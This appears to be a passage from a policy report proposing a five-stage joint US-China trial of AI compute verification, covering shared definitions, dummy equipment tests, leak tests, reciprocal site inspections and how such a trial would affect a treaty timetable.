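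Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither Xinhua's report nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions verification or a separate session of the AI dialogue. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

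The military promise would be very hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers there are, but not whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or approved it without reading it. Exchanging test methods is a better start, because specialists who compare tests have to agree on what each one measures.

### Proposals for joint technical work

Some Chinese scholars have suggested work of this kind. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping US–Chinese framework unrealistic and proposed narrower projects, including technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, talks on terminology, and joint or parallel exercises. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wants to turn the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept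 being "folded passively" into assessments that the United States defines alone. These scholars do not speak for their government, but a trial that ignored Cai's condition would probably not win Beijing's support.

Bucknall and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They judge joint research by whether it could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. By these tests, research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for rivals to do together, partly because a method for checking a data centre does little to help anyone build a better model.

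Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" and want specialists to prepare the technical work even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They also warn that people who apply nuclear history to AI often confuse two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while the parties to an arms control treaty check one another. A US–Chinese AI agreement would be of the second kind, so both governments would have to help design the trial.

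They would also have to choose the chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Amodo already uses H200s in its pilot, so they are an obvious choice for a first joint test. But Bessent also said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own chips. A system that worked only on the H200 might miss much of China's future computing, so later tests would need Chinese chips too.

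### How a better monitor can make agreement harder

Daley argues that the problems of AI verification feed one another, so an improvement in one can worsen another. Take an agreement that requires each country to declare its large training runs, and suppose that inspectors want power readings from every data centre once a minute. The readings would help them notice an undeclared run. They might also show how often a laboratory starts experiments and how often its equipment fails. The two sides could then get into a loop:

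1. The host worries about what the readings reveal and offers only weekly totals.
2. The weekly totals leave the inspectors less sure that the host is hiding nothing.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country use this doubt to demand more access, such as visits.
4. Visits would expose more secrets, so the host becomes even more cautious.

Better AI can speed up the loop. Analysts could use it to combine the weekly totals with satellite images, hiring records and data on chip deliveries. This could recover some of the lost certainty, but the analysts would also learn more of the host's secrets. The host also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from the inspectors' stored data. It may respond to a better monitor by handing over less data, which could leave the two sides further from agreement than they were with a worse monitor.

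Daley does not show how often this would happen. The loop is strongest when detection and exposure rise together, and designers can sometimes separate the two. For example, if inspectors deleted detailed readings after a month, they could still catch a run in progress, and the host would have less to fear from future analysis. However, the inspectors could no longer re-examine old records, which Cankaya's design for network taps is meant to allow.

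Daley calls this kind of separation *filterability*. A filterable system lets inspectors learn whether the host is complying without learning much else, and lets the host check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that this would work against a determined state.

The third step of the loop is political, because no instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Daley proposes agreeing beforehand on which threats to test, disclosing who pays for the tests, having others repeat them and publishing the uncertainty in the results. A panel that both sides trust could handle the more sensitive tests.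 Opponents could still raise new doubts, but they would find it harder to present every imaginable evasion as a fatal flaw.

A trial has to measure what a system detects, how quickly it detects it, and what information it leaks. If engineers improve detection, they should repeat the leak test.

### Five stages

The two countries could start with the work that exposes the least and add risk gradually. The figures below are invented, and they would have to negotiate the real ones.

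| Stage | Entry condition | Pass mark | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared vocabulary | Both governments let named specialists meet | Two national teams, working separately, classify at least 48 of 50 sample jobs the same way | 4 months |
| 2. Dummy equipment | Both sides accept the definitions and have identical kits | The system finds 60 of 60 staged breaches, gives no false alarms in 3,000 honest jobs and passes a leak test | 6 months |
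| 3. One site in each country | Both sites are ready, and each side has certified and authenticated the equipment | The system finds all 20 planted breaches within ten days, and each host clears itself after a staged false alarm | 6 months |
| 4. Trial period without penalties | The governments agree on who will handle awkward findings | Inspectors account for 98% of chip time, and the teams explain 95% of alarms within two weeks | 12 months |
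| 5. Reliance | A treaty is in force, and the system has passed stage 4 | The system passes a new test every year | Approval lapses after two years unless both sides renew it |

If a system missed its pass mark by the end date, the parties would stop or choose an easier claim to check. For example, instead of trying to show that certain chips run only finished models, they might show only that the chips are still in the declared building. Neither side could extend a stage alone.

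**Shared vocabulary** could decide whether an agreement works. Suppose a treaty allows certain chips to run only inference. In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, a model answers many questions, and the developer uses scores for those answers to improve it. The chips that produce the answers are running inference, but that inference makes up much of the computation in training. Unless the parties have decided how to classify this, even an inspector with perfect instruments would not know whether to report a breach. The 50 sample jobs should include plenty of such cases. This work requires no access to secret information, so the existing dialogue could take it on.

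Dummy equipment could be a rack of H200s running an openly available model on invented data. Each country could run the same tests at home and exchange the results, similar to the parallel exercises Xiao suggests. They should then swap equipment, in case one side has tuned its own to pass the tests.

In the leak test, the host plants a secret in each of 40 runs by picking one of 16 settings at random. An attack team receives everything an inspector would receive from all 40 runs and tries to name the setting used in each. With no useful information, the team would get 2.5 right on average. If the pass mark is five or fewer correct answers, a system that leaks nothing about the setting will pass 96 per cent of the time, while one that lets the team name a quarter of the settings correctly will pass only about 4 per cent of the time. The test shows only whether the planted secret leaks, so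 the host should repeat it with each kind of information it wants to protect.

**One site in each country** would satisfy Cai's demand for reciprocity. As in 1988, each side would work on the other's territory, this time in a small data centre doing real but unremarkable work. Both tests should take place in the same month so that neither host exposes itself first. Even 20 detections out of 20 would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 14 per cent, so this stage would add little evidence about accuracy. It would mostly test whether foreign technicians can install the equipment, keep it running and settle arguments with their hosts.

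The ten-day deadline reflects another of Daley's points. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the host has finished and copied the model, the warning comes too late. An alarm in the first ten days of a 90-day run would leave time to respond.

**The trial period** would cover several working data centres. The proposed limit should already be in force, because without one, a party that plans to cheat later loses nothing by behaving well during the trial. With a pass mark of 98 per cent, a data centre with 10,000 chips could pass with the equivalent of 200 unexplained, and the parties would have to decide whether to accept that. An awkward finding could still alarm a government, so the most serious findings could go straight to senior officials, perhaps through the new incident channel.

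**Reliance** begins when a finding can have legal consequences. Approval should still expire, because chips, software and methods of evasion will change.

AI-based monitoring could follow the same sequence. To test a model that counts missile launchers, the parties would define a launcher, photograph dummy launchers at a test range and then set up scenes at one real base in each country. The early stages might go faster because satellites can already photograph the bases. The later stages could be just as slow, since a government would still have to accept a model's count of its own weapons.

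### What a trial does to the timetable

Suppose, using invented durations, that a treaty takes 24 months to negotiate and another 12 to ratify. Without a trial, technical preparation starts when the governments sign. Engineers and officials then need 30 months to build equipment that both sides accept, write procedures and train staff. The first four stages of the trial last 28 months and reduce this preparation to six months. Those six months can begin only after both the trial and the negotiation have finished.

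Ratification and technical preparation can overlap, so only the longer of the two matters. Without a trial, the parties can rely on the system after

24 + max(12, 30) = 54 months

If the trial and the negotiation start together, the treaty is ratified after 36 months and the equipment is ready after 34, so the wait is

max(24 + 12, 28 + 6) = 36 months

Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

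| Situation | Without a trial | With a trial | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial starts with the negotiation | 54 months | 36 months | 18 months |
| Trial starts a year into the negotiation | 54 months | 46 months | 8 months |
| Negotiation waits until the trial is over | 54 months | 64 months | 10 months lost |
| Trial starts with the negotiation, but ratification takes five years | 84 months | 84 months | None |
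| Trial starts with the negotiation, but preparation without one would take only ten months | 36 months | 36 months | None |

In the first case, a faster trial would save no more time, because the parties would still have to wait for ratification. If ratification takes five years, better preparation makes no difference. The wait can be even longer, as with Open Skies, which took nearly ten years to enter into force. The last row applies to simple methods such as counting chips, so engineers should use joint trials mainly for harder methods, such as network taps and recomputation.

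A trial held before negotiations begin can also save time, provided that the governments are not yet ready to negotiate. If talks were three years away, a trial that began now would finish eight months before they started. The parties could then rely on the system after 72 months instead of 90, again saving 18 months. This case is closest to the present situation, since Washington and Beijing are not negotiating limits on AI. The risk is that some of the equipment would be out of date by the time the parties needed it.

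### Delay and leaks

A government could use a trial to put off an agreement, as some American officials hoped to do with CORRTEX in the 1980s. Some Americans also worry about delay in the race to develop AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a US think tank, published a critique arguing that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up, and that arms control suits weapons that inspectors can count, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology.

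The first three stages would answer part of this objection, because they limit neither country's development. They also check claims about chips and computing jobs, which inspectors can count, unlike "AI" itself. The objection is strongest for stage 4, where the limit could put the leading country at a disadvantage. The best protection against delay in reaching an agreement is to keep negotiating during the trial and use simpler methods in the meantime. End dates and written pass marks also help, though a government that wants delay can still ask for a stricter standard, as long as it does so openly.

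The early stages carry less risk of leaking secrets because they use public models and invented data. In later stages, inspectors might be able to run a program on private data without seeing it. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit, showed how several parties could inspect the same code and then run it on data they did not want to reveal to one another. But these organisations were not military rivals, and checking the code does not rule out tampering with the chip that runs it. A country that joined stage 3 would still have to accept that some information might leak.

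### Models that change during the trial

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI developers can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The first four stages would take 28 months, long enough for developers to replace their leading models several times.

The trial would not have to start again with each new model, because a network tap copies traffic whichever model produces it, and data centres replace chips less often than developers release models. A limit on computing is more likely to go out of date. If developers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, a training run at the original limit could, by the end of the trial, achieve what would have taken five times as much computing at the start. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities without new training by using more computing when they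 answer a question. The trial should therefore test how accurately inspectors can measure computing, and the negotiators should set the limit as late as they can and review it often.

Daley also recommends short testing cycles that the parties can revise as they go. The seismic experts spent two decades on the test-ban network, which is too long for an AI equivalent. If a chip or piece of software changed, the parties could repeat the dummy tests on the affected part while the rest of the trial continued.

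### Trusting the result too much

A trial that finds no problems could make a government less watchful than it should be. The stages above test only how well inspectors monitor declared data centres, but a cheater might build a secret one.

Each country could privately test how hard such a site is to find by asking its intelligence analysts to look for data centres on its own territory without using domestic records. It would probably not share the results, because they would show a rival how to hide one. The joint report should therefore list the kinds of breach the teams staged and state that they did not test the search for secret sites. Both governments would have to keep looking for such sites by other means.

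### A leader that does not want limits

The hardest case is a country that expects to win the AI race and wants no limits. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". A government that takes this literally has little reason to let a rival monitor its training runs. Daley accepts that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

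A trial cannot solve this problem, but the leader may change its views if it becomes less sure that its lead will last, or if an accident frightens both governments. Some people in the American industry already want better tools. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

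The first two stages make sense even for a leader that rejects limits today, because they reveal almost nothing and involve no commitment. The third and fourth require more, and a government that saw no prospect of an agreement would have good reason to refuse them. If it later changed its mind, the first two stages would already have produced agreed definitions and tested equipment, and its specialists would know their counterparts.
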